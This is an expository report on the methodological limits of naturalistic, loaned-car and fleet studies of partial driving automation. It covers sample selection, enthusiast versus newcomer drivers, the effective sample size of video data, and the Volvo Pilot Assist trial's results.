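# Methodological limits of on-road and fleet studies of partial driving automation

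## What on-road studies of partial automation try to measure

Partial driving automation is driver assistance that steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver keeps watching the road. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Cadillac's Super Cruise. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) classifies partial automation as Level 2 on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a speed and a following distance but does not steer, is Level 1.

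Partial automation is still fairly rare. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, cite an estimate that about 4% of vehicles registered in the United States in 2022 had both ACC and lane centering. They also cite federal investigations of fatal crashes, and in several of these, investigators concluded that driver inattention played a major role. Because crash investigations cover only drives that ended in a crash, researchers have put cameras and sensors into cars on public roads to learn what drivers do on other drives.

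### The supervising driver

SAE's definition, reproduced in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), gives the driver three duties: doing whatever part of the driving the system leaves undone, supervising the system and intervening when safety requires it, and deciding when the system should be on. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, states the same rule more bluntly: you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering.

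Drivers using partial automation have to watch the traffic, their lane position and the icons that show whether the system is still active. They also have to anticipate where the system is likely to stop working. In the Volvos that Reagan and colleagues lent to volunteers, a researcher noticed that an early version of the steering function disengaged in curves, in tunnels and beside exits without lane lines. Many cars also monitor the driver and issue attention reminders, which are alerts to hold the wheel or look at the road. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) observes that no car on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so cars infer engagement from the driver's hands or gaze. Researchers who work from video have to infer it in much the same way.

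SAE's definition describes the driver's intended role in the system's design. In SAE's own example, a driver who neglects the road with ACC engaged still has the role of driver. Finding out how far drivers' behavior departs from that role requires observation.

### Complacency, distraction, trust and reasonable easing

Complacency means monitoring the automation less than its real failure rate and the road situation require, so the required amount of monitoring varies with both. At 65 mph, a car covers about 58 meters during a two-second glance at the center screen. If a stopped truck is 300 meters ahead on an empty, straight freeway when the glance begins, the driver still has about 240 meters after looking up, roughly twice what an alert driver needs to stop on a dry surface. In dense traffic, a car 40 meters behind a van travels farther than the whole gap during the same glance. A system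 that loses the lane every few miles also needs closer watching than one that loses it once a year.

Distraction is a shift of attention from driving to something else, and it also happens in cars without automation. A driver who turns toward a crying child is distracted, whatever he or she believes about the steering. Complacency is a failure to keep checking what the system is doing, and it can occur even when the driver is facing the road and holding nothing else. The two often occur together. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency arises under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Road studies mostly count these competing tasks, called secondary tasks, which include anything the driver does besides driving, such as handling a phone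 or eating.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking drivers about it. Russell and colleagues collected trust ratings at intervals over each driver's four weeks. A high rating is not evidence of complacency on its own, because high trust in a reliable system can be well founded, and a driver who trusts the steering may still watch it.

The hardest distinction to draw is between complacency and a reasonable easing of attention. If the car holds its lane dependably, some of the checking that manual driving requires becomes unnecessary. Reagan and colleagues accept that, all else equal, a secondary task should be safer with ACC and lane centering than without them, but they note that nobody has yet demonstrated this and that misuse could cancel the gain. Suppose a driver looks at the road 85% of the time in manual driving and 78% with automation on. The seven-point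 drop is harmless if safe driving with that system on that road requires 75%, but it is complacency if the requirement is 82%. Road studies can estimate the drop, but the required level is much harder to establish. Researchers tend to argue for it indirectly, from evidence that looking away raises crash risk in manual driving. Reagan and colleagues concede that the crash risk of some behaviors they counted is unclear.

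### Five sources of evidence

The most naturalistic evidence comes from cameras fitted in owners' own cars. The largest published example is the MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology study (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017). Its recorders combine video of the driver's face, the cabin and the road ahead with location, motion and the messages on the car's internal data network. Owners took part for more than a year. Fridman and colleagues define naturalistic driving as driving not constrained by a strict experimental design, and they aim to record behavior while disturbing it as little as possible. By 2017 the project had collected 511,638 miles of driving and 7.1 billion video frames, far more than people could code by hand, so the team used computer vision.

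Loaned-car trials also use cameras and let drivers choose their routes, but the drivers are recruits rather than owners. The MIT project also lent out its own cars for a month at a time to observe how people learn a newly acquired system. Russell and colleagues lent each of ten cars to twelve drivers in turn, balancing each group of twelve between men and women and between two age bands, 25 to 39 and 40 to 54. The drivers received training modeled on what a dealer would give a buyer. In *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, Stapel, Happee and colleagues lent instrumented cars to people without experience of automation. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, analyzed both borrowers and owners, using one naturalistic data set from each group. Both groups were recruited around Washington, D.C.

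On instructed drives, an experimenter sits in the car and tells the driver which road to take, which system to use and what task to do, choices that a naturalistic study leaves to the driver. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) sponsored such drives with the University of Utah, in which drivers completed the same protocol before and after some weeks of ordinary use. Some studies combine the two approaches. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, let people commute as usual but instructed them to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, added experimental control conditions to six to eight weeks of naturalistic driving and called the result a hybrid.

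Manufacturers have their own fleet data, the records that many production or test cars send back to the company. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) uses such records from Mercedes-Benz cars to relate touchscreen use and glances to the level of automation. Researchers do not have to recruit drivers or install cameras, but they can use only the signals the cars already produce.

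Volunteers have recently begun to supply logs as well. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled 16,446 clips from cars running software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. They recorded some of the clips around Tampa, and the community contributed others. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car maker's own system was driving and openpilot only logged the data. Each clip includes video of the road, the car's motion, the driver's pedal and steering inputs, and the state of the automation. The released files contain no video of the driver, so they show when the driver took over but not where the driver had been looking.

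### The quantity wanted

All five sources bear on one comparison: how much the attention of the same driver, on the same road and in the same traffic, changes when the automation is on rather than off. The average should run over the people who really use these systems and the miles they really drive with them. As a formula:

Δ = Σ w(i, s) × [A_on(i, s) − A_off(i, s)]

Here *i* is a driver and *s* is a situation, meaning a particular combination of road, traffic, light and weather. A is the driver's attention, such as the percentage of time with eyes on the road, either with automation on or in manual driving. The weight w is the share of all miles under partial automation that driver *i* covers in situation *s*. A negative Δ means that drivers are less attentive with the automation on.

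Weighting by miles changes the average even with two drivers. One covers 300 automated miles a week and drops from 85% to 80%. The other covers 100 and drops from 85% to 73%. The plain average change is −8.5 points, while the average weighted by miles is −6.75. Reagan and colleagues argue that the safety effects of automation depend most on the people who commute and use it heavily.

Automation is either on or off at any given moment, so nobody can observe the same moment under both conditions. Each study design needs a substitute for the condition it cannot observe, and in a naturalistic study the drivers choose when to use the automation. At 40 mph or more, the drivers whom Russell and colleagues followed covered 70,384 miles with automated steering and speed control both active, 50,454 with one of them active and 42,431 with neither. Comparing these groups means comparing different miles,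 driven on roads and in traffic that the drivers had judged suitable or unsuitable for the system.

Most limits of method can be traced to a particular term:

- The weights w go wrong when the sample differs from ordinary users, as it may with enthusiastic owners or first-time borrowers, and when a study leaves out city streets or bad weather. With few drivers, the estimated sum also swings widely from one sample to the next.
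- The match in *s* fails when people switch the automation on in light traffic and off in heavy traffic. The subtraction then mixes the effect of the system with the effect of the road.
- A_off is missing if a study has no manual baseline, that is, no driving without automation to compare with. It also changes meaning if "off" includes ACC. The off state that Mueller and colleagues coded covered both manual driving and driving with speed control alone.
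- Reactivity, a change in behavior caused by knowing that one is observed, can raise A_on and A_off together. An equal rise cancels out and an unequal one does not. Training and the novelty of the first weeks act mainly on A_on.
- A itself suffers from coding errors, and even a perfectly coded gaze is only a stand-in for attention.

A manufacturer's control over data can affect any of these terms, because the company chooses which cars, trips and signals outsiders may examine.

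Researchers also measure A in different ways. Russell and colleagues looked for non-driving tasks in 15-second samples of video and measured how long drivers' eyes were off the road. Reagan and colleagues recorded for each second whether the driver was busy with a phone, the car's controls, food or grooming. The Utah team used a detection response task, in which the driver reacts to a small repeated signal. Slow or missed reactions indicate a heavier mental load. Because these measures differ, two studies can report different signs for Δ without contradicting each other.

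A bias *overstates* complacency if it makes drivers look less attentive under automation than they are, and *understates* it if it makes them look more attentive. If the true Δ is −6 points, an estimate of −14 overstates complacency and an estimate of −1 understates it. For measures of inattention, such as time spent on a phone, the signs are reversed but the same definitions apply. Some limits shift the estimate in a known direction, while others, especially a small sample, can shift it either way.

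### The main studies and their disagreement

The designs differ in nearly every term of the formula.

| Study | Vehicle | Drivers | Duration | Roads | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman and colleagues | 29 cars, of which 23 Tesla Model S or X | 122 | Over a year (owners) or one month (borrowers) | Unrestricted | Left to each later analysis |
| Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control* | Tesla | 16 owners | Moments drawn from everyday driving | Free-flowing highway | Switching Autopilot on, steady use, switching it off |
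| Russell and colleagues | 10 cars of five makes | 120 | 4 weeks | Washington, D.C., region | Steering and speed control both on, one on, neither on |
| Gaspar and Carney | Tesla Model S | 10 | 1 week | Commute on a busy interstate | Autopilot on or off |
| Reagan and colleagues | Two Volvo S90s | 29 | 4 weeks | Limited-access roads (entered and left only by ramps), above 25 mph | Manual, ACC, Pilot Assist; first and second fortnight |
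| Mueller and colleagues | 2020 Tesla Model 3 | 14 | 1 month | Wherever drivers used Autopilot | Before, during and after attention reminders; earlier and later weeks |
| AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety | Level 2 cars | The same people tested twice | Two sessions some weeks apart | Set protocol on public roads | Level 2 and manual; before and after regular use |
| Wang and Zhou | 99 models | 364 | 20-second clips from 2,585 drives | City and faster roads, mostly in North America | Before and after the automation disengages |

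The studies reach conflicting conclusions. Fridman and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* that drivers maintained "functional vigilance" in a large set of Autopilot drives. Reagan and colleagues found more visual-manual distraction with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, though in some groups of drivers the difference appeared only after the first two weeks. On the Utah drives, the detection task results suggested that workload was higher with Level 2 automation than without it.

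## Who takes part: enthusiast owners and recruited newcomers

Drivers in road studies are not a random sample of everyone who uses partial automation. To be included, a driver has to get a car with the system, agree to let researchers record their driving, and use the system often enough to produce usable data. Each of these steps can favor drivers whose attention changes unusually much, or unusually little, when the automation is on.

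### Buying, agreeing and using

The age and sex of people who use partial automation vary by brand. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 regular users in the United States in 2021, about 200 each for General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan/Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. Men made up 71% of the Autopilot users and 68% of the Super Cruise users, but only 52% of the ProPILOT Assist users. Sixty-one percent of the Super Cruise users were 55 or older, compared with 31% of the Autopilot users.

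Their reported habits also differed. Among Super Cruise users, 54% said they at least sometimes looked away from the road for more than a few seconds with the system on, and 12% said they did so with it off. The figures were 44% and 19% for Autopilot, and 22% and 10% for ProPILOT Assist. These figures are self-reported and measure shares of people, not of driving time. Even so, the increase was 42 percentage points for Super Cruise users and 12 for ProPILOT Assist users, so a study of a single brand could find an increase almost anywhere in that range.

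Such a study also cannot separate the effects of a system from differences among the people who bought it. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving under certain conditions. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, an article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that ProPILOT Assist stays on when the driver steers within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centering the car. Either feature might explain part of the gap. The interview method might also explain part of it, since 180 of the 200 Super Cruise users answered by phone and 135 of the 202 Autopilot users answered online.

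Owner samples often miss people who drive these cars without having bought them new. Used vehicles account for about 70% of US passenger vehicle sales, according to figures cited in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's survey of 3,466 drivers, buyers of new cars were a few years older than buyers of used cars, reported higher incomes, and rated their own understanding of ACC and lane centering more highly. The two groups did about equally well on a test of that understanding, and reported similar use of the systems and similar attitudes toward them.

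That is mildly reassuring about used-car buyers, because a difference in income matters only if it comes with a difference in how attention changes. But Mason and colleagues recruited a convenience sample from a crowdsourcing platform, so they compared only new-car and used-car buyers who take online surveys. Less is known about renters and borrowers. Most of those whose vehicle had the systems used them, but few said anyone had talked to them about what the systems did.

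Agreeing to be filmed is a bigger commitment than answering a questionnaire, and many people refuse even that. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, 2,068 of the 8,464 people contacted refused before anyone could establish whether they were eligible. The owners whom Dunn and colleagues studied accepted cameras on their faces, hands and feet for about a year and could earn $3,850 for taking part. Drivers who habitually text at the wheel have a reason to decline, and if automation makes that habit worse, a study that loses them will understate complacency. Owners who are proud of what their car can do may be glad to show it off, which could lead a study to overstate it. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection is possible, but researchers cannot estimate the direction of the bias without knowing something about the people who refused.

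Equipment limits can also exclude drivers. Dunn and colleagues recruited 50 owners but analyzed only 30, mainly because their software could not reliably read the dashboard icons in the other cars. Twelve of the 30 drove Teslas.

Mueller and colleagues also excluded 256 owners who never or almost never used their system, roughly three for every seven they kept. They believe regular users probably think differently from owners who rarely use the system or have stopped using it, and from future buyers who are not early adopters.

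Heavy users can supply more of a study's data than light users. Dunn and colleagues sampled their two groups differently. For owners, they planned to take eight 10-second samples per driver with steering and speed control both active, so that light users would count as much as heavy ones. They obtained 200 of the planned 240 samples, and the resulting figures describe something close to an average driver. For borrowers, they took a 15-second sample from every period of activation above 40 mph on roads with visible lane markings. This gave more weight to people who switched the system on often, so the borrowers' figures are closer to describing an average activation.

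### The size and direction of the bias

Let Δ now stand for the change in a driver's *inattention* under automation, so that a positive number means less attention with the system on. Let S equal 1 for a user who takes part in the study and 0 for a user who does not. The participants' average then differs from the average over all users by

E[Δ | S = 1] − E[Δ] = Cov(S, Δ) / P(S)

P(S) is the probability that a user takes part, and Cov(S, Δ) is the covariance between taking part and Δ, which is positive when drivers with a large Δ are more likely to take part. The average Δ among participants is E[SΔ] / P(S). By the definition of covariance, E[SΔ] equals Cov(S, Δ) + P(S) × E[Δ], so dividing by P(S) gives the true average, E[Δ], plus Cov(S, Δ) / P(S).

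The estimate overstates complacency if the covariance is positive and understates it if the covariance is negative. If the covariance is zero, even a sample of only wealthy young men would give the right answer on average. An unusual sample is a reason for suspicion, but only traits linked to Δ cause bias.

Suppose a system has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are enthusiasts. A study records 100 drivers, 80 of them enthusiasts. Automation raises inattention by 4 percentage points in enthusiasts and by 12 in everyone else.

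- Average over all users: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.2 points
- Average in the study: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 points

Here P(S) is 0.01 and the covariance is −0.056, so the formula gives a bias of −5.6 points. The researchers would report half the true effect. If the two effects are swapped, with a rise of 12 points for enthusiasts and 4 for others, the study average becomes 10.4 and the true average 4.8, so the same recruitment would overstate complacency by 5.6 points.

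With two groups, the bias is the excess share of enthusiasts in the sample (0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7) multiplied by the difference between the groups' effects (4 − 12 = −8). Researchers can often guess the excess share reasonably well, but the difference in effects is much harder to determine.

Reweighting can help only if the study includes some ordinary users and the researchers can identify them. In the example, the 20 ordinary users would have to carry 90% of the weight, which cuts the precision to roughly that of 25 equally weighted drivers. Researchers could also check how unusual their volunteers are by asking them the same attitude questions as a general survey and comparing the answers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on such surveys, with between 1,804 and 2,218 responses a year,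 weighted to be nationally representative. However, the comparison would be with drivers in general, not with users of partial automation.

Some overrepresentation of heavy users is appropriate because the aim is to estimate the average effect per automated mile. If each enthusiast in the example drives five times as many automated miles as another user, enthusiasts account for 36% of those miles. The true effect per mile is then 9.1 points, so an estimate of 5.6 points, which weights participants equally, is too low by 3.5 points rather than 5.6 points.

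### Daily Autopilot users and openpilot contributors

One early owner study sampled enthusiasts almost entirely. Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, recorded 16 Tesla owners, aged 25 to 60, in their own cars for three consecutive days. Fourteen were men, and all 16 were dedicated Autopilot users who switched it on daily, mainly on highways.

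With Autopilot on, the owners' glances away from the road were somewhat like those of drivers tuning a radio in manual driving, but much more variable. The owners also split into two types, those who mostly kept their hands on the wheel while Autopilot was active and those who mostly kept them off, but hand position was unrelated to where they looked.

This is useful evidence about committed users. Extending it to Autopilot users in general assumes that daily use is unrelated to Δ, which cannot be tested with these data because no light users took part. If only enthusiasts had taken part in the worked example, the study would have found 4 points when the true value was 11.2, or 12 when it was 4.8. The split over the steering wheel also suggests that enthusiasts are not a single type of driver.

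ADAS-TO, the collection of openpilot clips that Wang and Zhou assembled, is far larger, with 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers. Its volunteers may be even less typical, because running openpilot probably takes more interest in the technology than ordering an option from a dealer. That applies even to the clips in which the factory system was driving, because openpilot still recorded them. The metadata that Wang and Zhou list for each clip identify the driver, the car and the drive, but they do not include age, sex or driving experience, which an outside researcher would need to reweight the sample.

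Each clip begins 10 seconds before the automation disengages and ends 10 seconds after. Wang and Zhou analyzed driver behavior in 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following traffic, and excluded those that led into a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, though the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

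The design selects moments as well as people, because a clip exists only if the automation disengaged. A driver who should have taken over but never did produces no clip. Treating these takeovers as representative of supervision in general would understate complacency, because the most complacent stretches of driving are the most likely to be missing.

A few contributors also supply a disproportionate share of the data. The drivers average 45 clips each, but in one model of what precedes disengagement, five of the 182 drivers account for 75 of the 308 disengagements. In that model, drivers were more likely to disengage when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking would allow. Removing the five drivers changed the odds ratio for this association only slightly, from 1.20 to 1.24. Wang and Zhou also tested their models on drivers left out of the fitting,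 which is good evidence that the results carry over to other contributors but cannot show that they carry over to people who would never contribute.

### Newcomers in loaned cars

Lending cars to people new to automation avoids the self-selection of buyers, but researchers still choose recruits who will drive a lot in a short time. Dunn and colleagues required borrowers to drive at least 60 miles every weekday and to own a smartphone with Bluetooth. They excluded anyone with a license suspension in the past seven years, or with more than two driving violations or an at-fault injury crash in the past three years. The 120 borrowers, whom Russell and colleagues also followed, averaged 1,810 miles each. The Boston-area commuters in Reagan and colleagues' Volvo trial were highly educated, and most had never driven with ACC.

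Drivers with long commutes and clean records may be more careful than average. They would then be less inattentive in both conditions, but the difference between the conditions might not change. Long highway commutes also give these newcomers, like enthusiasts, more opportunity to use the automation than a typical buyer has.

Dunn and colleagues analyzed owners and newcomers from the same metropolitan area with the same camera equipment and coding dictionary, so theirs is the closest available test of how the two kinds of sample differ. In the table, "off" means that both functions were available but neither was active.

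| | Owners | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analyzed | 30 (22 men, 8 women) | 120 (60 men, 60 women) |
| Age | 25 to 77 | 25 to 54 |
| Cars | Their own | 10 loaned cars of five makes |
| Time recorded | About a year | 4 weeks |
| Training by researchers | None | About 1.5 hours |
| Steering and speed control both active | 12% of hours | 17% of hours |
| Video samples | 10 seconds, on and off matched | 15 seconds, not matched |
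| Samples with a secondary task, off | 47% | 69% |
| Samples with a secondary task, on | 58% | 60% |
| Odds ratio, on versus off (95% interval) | 1.54 (1.03 to 2.30) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.86) |
| Average time with eyes off the road, off | 1.29 of 10 seconds | 2.70 of 15 seconds |
| Average time with eyes off the road, on | 2.02 of 10 seconds | 2.51 of 15 seconds |

Experienced owners did more secondary tasks with the automation on, and newcomers did fewer. Time with eyes off the road rose from about 13% to 20% for owners and fell from 18% to 17% for newcomers. These figures include mirror and instrument checks, because the coders counted only the windshield as on-road. The ratio of the owners' odds ratio to the newcomers' is about 2.1, with an approximate 95% interval of 1.4 to 3.3 if the two samples are treated as independent. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between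 the groups.

Whether secondary tasks rise or fall overall could depend on the mix of drivers. They rose by 11 points among owners and fell by 9 among newcomers, so a population in which 45% of drivers resembled these owners and 55% resembled these newcomers would show no change. If 80% resembled the owners, secondary tasks would rise by 7 points.

The groups differed in many other ways, however. Dunn and colleagues matched each owner's samples with the system on to samples with it off by time of day, weekday or weekend, and speed. They did not do this for newcomers, so road and traffic conditions could differ more between the newcomers' system-on and system-off samples. Several of the owners' cars only nudged the steering when the car drifted toward a lane line, which is not partial automation as SAE defines it. The newcomers' higher rate of secondary tasks in manual driving, 69% against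 47% for owners, must be partly due to their longer video samples, since a task is more likely to appear in 15 seconds than in 10.

Unfamiliar controls may also make newcomers seem inattentive. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues found that drivers new to partial automation took longer than experienced drivers on tasks involving the center screen or instrument panel. A driver looking for the radio settings in a borrowed car will seem inattentive whether or not the automation is on.

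Dunn and colleagues found that owners' odds of doing a task that occupied the eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high with the automation on as with it off. Five of the 30 owners had owned their cars for less than three months when they enrolled, and excluding them raised the figure to about 2. Because all 30 had chosen these cars, the increase suggests that experience, rather than enthusiasm, explains the behavior. But the increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the first estimate, which had an interval of 1.20 to 2.74.

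The other analysis covered only the Teslas, whose drivers showed no particular difference in secondary tasks between automation on and off. With automation on, 9.3% of their glances at things unrelated to driving lasted more than two seconds, compared with 6.7% in the whole owner sample. A study limited to these Tesla owners could have reported no increase in secondary tasks, but it would have raised more concern if it had measured long glances.

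Which group looks more complacent depends on the behavior measured. The share of samples in which owners exceeded the speed limit by at least 10 mph fell from 17.5% to 11% with the automation on. Among newcomers it rose from 16% to 19%, possibly because some did not realize they had to lower the set speed when the limit changed. Newcomers were drowsy in 5.4% of the samples with both functions active, while drowsiness was rare among owners.

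### Whether enthusiasts know more or trust more

The direction of the bias in a sample of enthusiasts depends on why they use the system so much. They may have learned its limits. A daily user who has seen the car drift at a particular exit can watch closely there and glance at the phone only where the steering has always held. Such drivers may not become much less attentive overall, and a study made up mostly of them would understate complacency.

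Some evidence is consistent with this. In a simulator study that Mason and colleagues cite, drivers who understood ACC better reacted faster in several situations where it failed to respond. Regular users have also had practice with failures. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, 48% of Autopilot users said their car had done something unexpected that forced them to intervene, and 76% of those recalled having at least one hand on the wheel the last time this happened.

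However, owners' knowledge advantage looks small when researchers measure it. Mason and colleagues describe a survey in which owners of cars with ACC scored 52% on knowledge of the system, against 47% for people who neither owned it nor had driven with it. Both groups knew similarly little about the system's limitations, which matter most for supervision.

Conversely, trust may drive use. If so, skeptics who leave the system off would be missing from the data, and people who trust it too much would be overrepresented. Mason and colleagues also summarize interviews with Volvo Cars employees, which yielded three types of driver: skeptics, "conscious users" who judge when the system is suitable, and enthusiasts who overtrust it and use it as often as possible, sometimes in unintended ways. A sample made up mostly of enthusiasts would overstate complacency among users as a whole.

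The survey of regular users gives this view some support. Fifty-three percent of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users told Mueller and colleagues that they were comfortable letting the system drive without watching the road. In *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), IIHS president David Harkey concluded that early adopters still have a poor understanding of the systems' limits. But the survey excluded people who hardly ever use their systems, so it cannot show that regular users are worse than anyone else. Users who feel comfortable not watching the road also may not look away when they drive.

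Both accounts may be partly right, since knowledge and trust can rise together. In another survey reviewed by Mason and colleagues, buyers who could give an acceptable description of a system also reported trusting it more.

The road data suggest that distraction increases more among experienced owners than among newcomers, so a few weeks in a borrowed car may not represent settled use. Dunn and colleagues compared owners with first-time borrowers, not keen owners with indifferent ones, so their results don't show how a sample like that of Shutko and colleagues is biased. The direction of the bias in samples of enthusiasts is still unknown.

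A better test would estimate Δ separately for light and heavy users of the same system, oversampling the light users' few automated miles. Following new owners until they become habitual users would also help, because the same cameras would record the same people at both stages. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute that may allow such comparisons, using recordings of more than 230 drivers for up to 18 months each. A larger sample will not by itself remove the selection bias, since sample size does not appear in the bias formula. Recruiting 1,600 daily Autopilot users instead of 16 would give a much more precise estimate of the same unrepresentative average.

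## Few drivers and few cars

Recruiting more drivers at least reduces random error. Recording the same drivers for longer helps much less, because each person's habits recur throughout the footage, even when it covers a month.

### Why hours of video do not replace drivers

Suppose a study codes n moments in total, with m moments from each driver. If moments from the same driver resemble one another, the study carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent moments:

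n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between drivers. It is 0 if two moments from one driver are no more alike than moments from two different drivers, and 1 if each driver's moments are all the same.

In the Volvo trial, Reagan and colleagues analyzed 138.8 hours of driving by 29 people, or about 500,000 seconds in total and 17,230 per driver. If ρ is 0.05, the denominator is about 862 and n_eff is about 580. Twice as much video from the same drivers would raise n_eff by less than one, because n_eff can never exceed the number of drivers divided by ρ. Twice as many drivers would raise n_eff to about 1,160.

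If drivers are distracted 15% of the time on average, a ρ of only 0.05 means that individual drivers' long-run rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. An average over 29 such drivers has a margin of error of about ±3 points, whereas treating every second as independent would give ±0.1 points.

The true ρ could easily be higher, and at 0.2 the limit falls to 145 observations. Even 580 is generous, because the formula treats any two seconds from one driver as equally alike, and consecutive seconds of the same phone call are much more alike than it assumes.

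Russell and colleagues' study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, drew 1,295 video samples of 15 seconds each, about 11 from each of 120 drivers, with automated steering and speed control both on. The samples total only 5.4 hours, but with the same ρ, they are equivalent to about 870 independent samples, more than the Volvo trial's 139 hours provide.

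The formula applies to an average level, such as the share of time that drivers are distracted with the automation on. For a change within drivers, the arithmetic is different. Someone who always fiddles with the radio does so with the automation on and off, so the habit cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The limit is then how much the effect of automation varies from driver to driver:

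SE = √((τ² + v) / k)

SE is the standard error of the average change, k is the number of drivers, τ is the standard deviation of the true change across drivers, and v is the variance of the error in measuring one driver's change. More video reduces v but not τ. If τ is 10 percentage points and v is zero, the 95% margins of error are as follows.

| Drivers | Margin of error for the average change |
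|---|---|
| 10 | ±7.2 points |
| 14 | ±5.8 points |
| 29 | ±3.8 points |
| 120 | ±1.8 points |

A study with ten drivers would usually miss a true increase in distraction of 4 points. To be statistically significant, an estimated increase would have to be at least 7.2 points, nearly twice the true value. Random error can make estimates of complacency too high or too low, but the significant increases that small studies report will tend to be too large.

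### The Volvo S90 trial

The Volvo trial began as a study of ten drivers, published in 2021. Those drivers were more likely to be distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but only in the last two of their four weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) added two more samples and analyzed all three in the same way. This is close to repeating a small study twice, which is rare in this field.

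The researchers lent out two 2017 Volvo S90s between November 2016 and May 2019. Groups A and B had ten drivers each. Group C had nine because the researchers dropped a tenth who made no trips on limited-access roads in the second fortnight. The table gives the hours analyzed in each mode and the share of that time drivers spent using their eyes and hands for something other than driving.

| Group and mode | Hours, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, weeks 1–2 | Hours, weeks 3–4 | Distracted, weeks 3–4 |
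|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, manual | 15.9 | 12.1% | 13.6 | 16.8% |
| A, ACC | 2.4 | 7.6% | 0.9 | 9.8% |
| A, Pilot Assist | 1.6 | 5.7% | 1.0 | 18.8% |
| B, manual | 14.6 | 12.8% | 9.2 | 9.6% |
| B, ACC | 1.3 | 14.7% | 0.8 | 16.3% |
| B, Pilot Assist | 2.4 | 7.4% | 0.6 | 24.7% |
| C, manual | 15.6 | 15.2% | 17.1 | 18.7% |
| C, ACC | 7.6 | 18.7% | 8.2 | 17.9% |
| C, Pilot Assist | 18.0 | 31.8% | 7.9 | 33.7% |

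Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, and later more distracted. Group C was about twice as distracted with Pilot Assist from the start and changed little. A team that had studied only one group would have concluded that distraction builds up over a few weeks if it had picked group A, or that it appears at once if it had picked group C.

Pooling the three groups hides this. Over all four weeks, the 29 drivers were distracted for 28.5% of their time with Pilot Assist and 14.6% of their time driving manually, a difference of 14 percentage points. But group C accounts for 82% of the Pilot Assist hours. Compared with manual driving, distraction with Pilot Assist was 3.5 points lower in group A, 0.7 points lower in group B and 15.3 points higher in group C. Weighting the groups equally reduces the average increase to 3.7 points.

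Weighting drivers by hours gives an estimate closer to the average per automated mile, but a less precise one. Even if everyone within a group had used Pilot Assist equally, weighting the 29 drivers by their hours would give about the same precision as 13 equally weighted drivers. The headline difference of 14 points mostly reflects nine drivers.

Some cells of the table are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for a total of 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, or less than four minutes per driver. Eating, grooming and similar tasks took up 24% of that time, compared with 1.1% in the first fortnight. The odds of such a task were 23.67 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first, with a 95% interval from 7.18 to 78.0.

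This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from only about 23 episodes, an estimate based on their average length of 22 seconds. The standard deviation was 59 seconds, so at least one episode must have lasted nearly three minutes. A single episode, such as one driver eating breakfast, could therefore account for about 8 of the 24 percentage points.

The widest interval in the trial is for phone handling by group A drivers with Pilot Assist on. They handled a phone for 1.3% of the time in the first fortnight and 6.3% in the second, giving an odds ratio of 6.57 with an interval from 0.04 to 1,065. That range includes both a 96% fall in the odds and a thousandfold rise. Based on the hours driven and the average length of an episode, these percentages represent about two episodes in the first fortnight and about seven in the second. In group B, phone handling and hands-free driving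 were so rare that the statistical procedure failed, and Reagan and colleagues left those cells blank.

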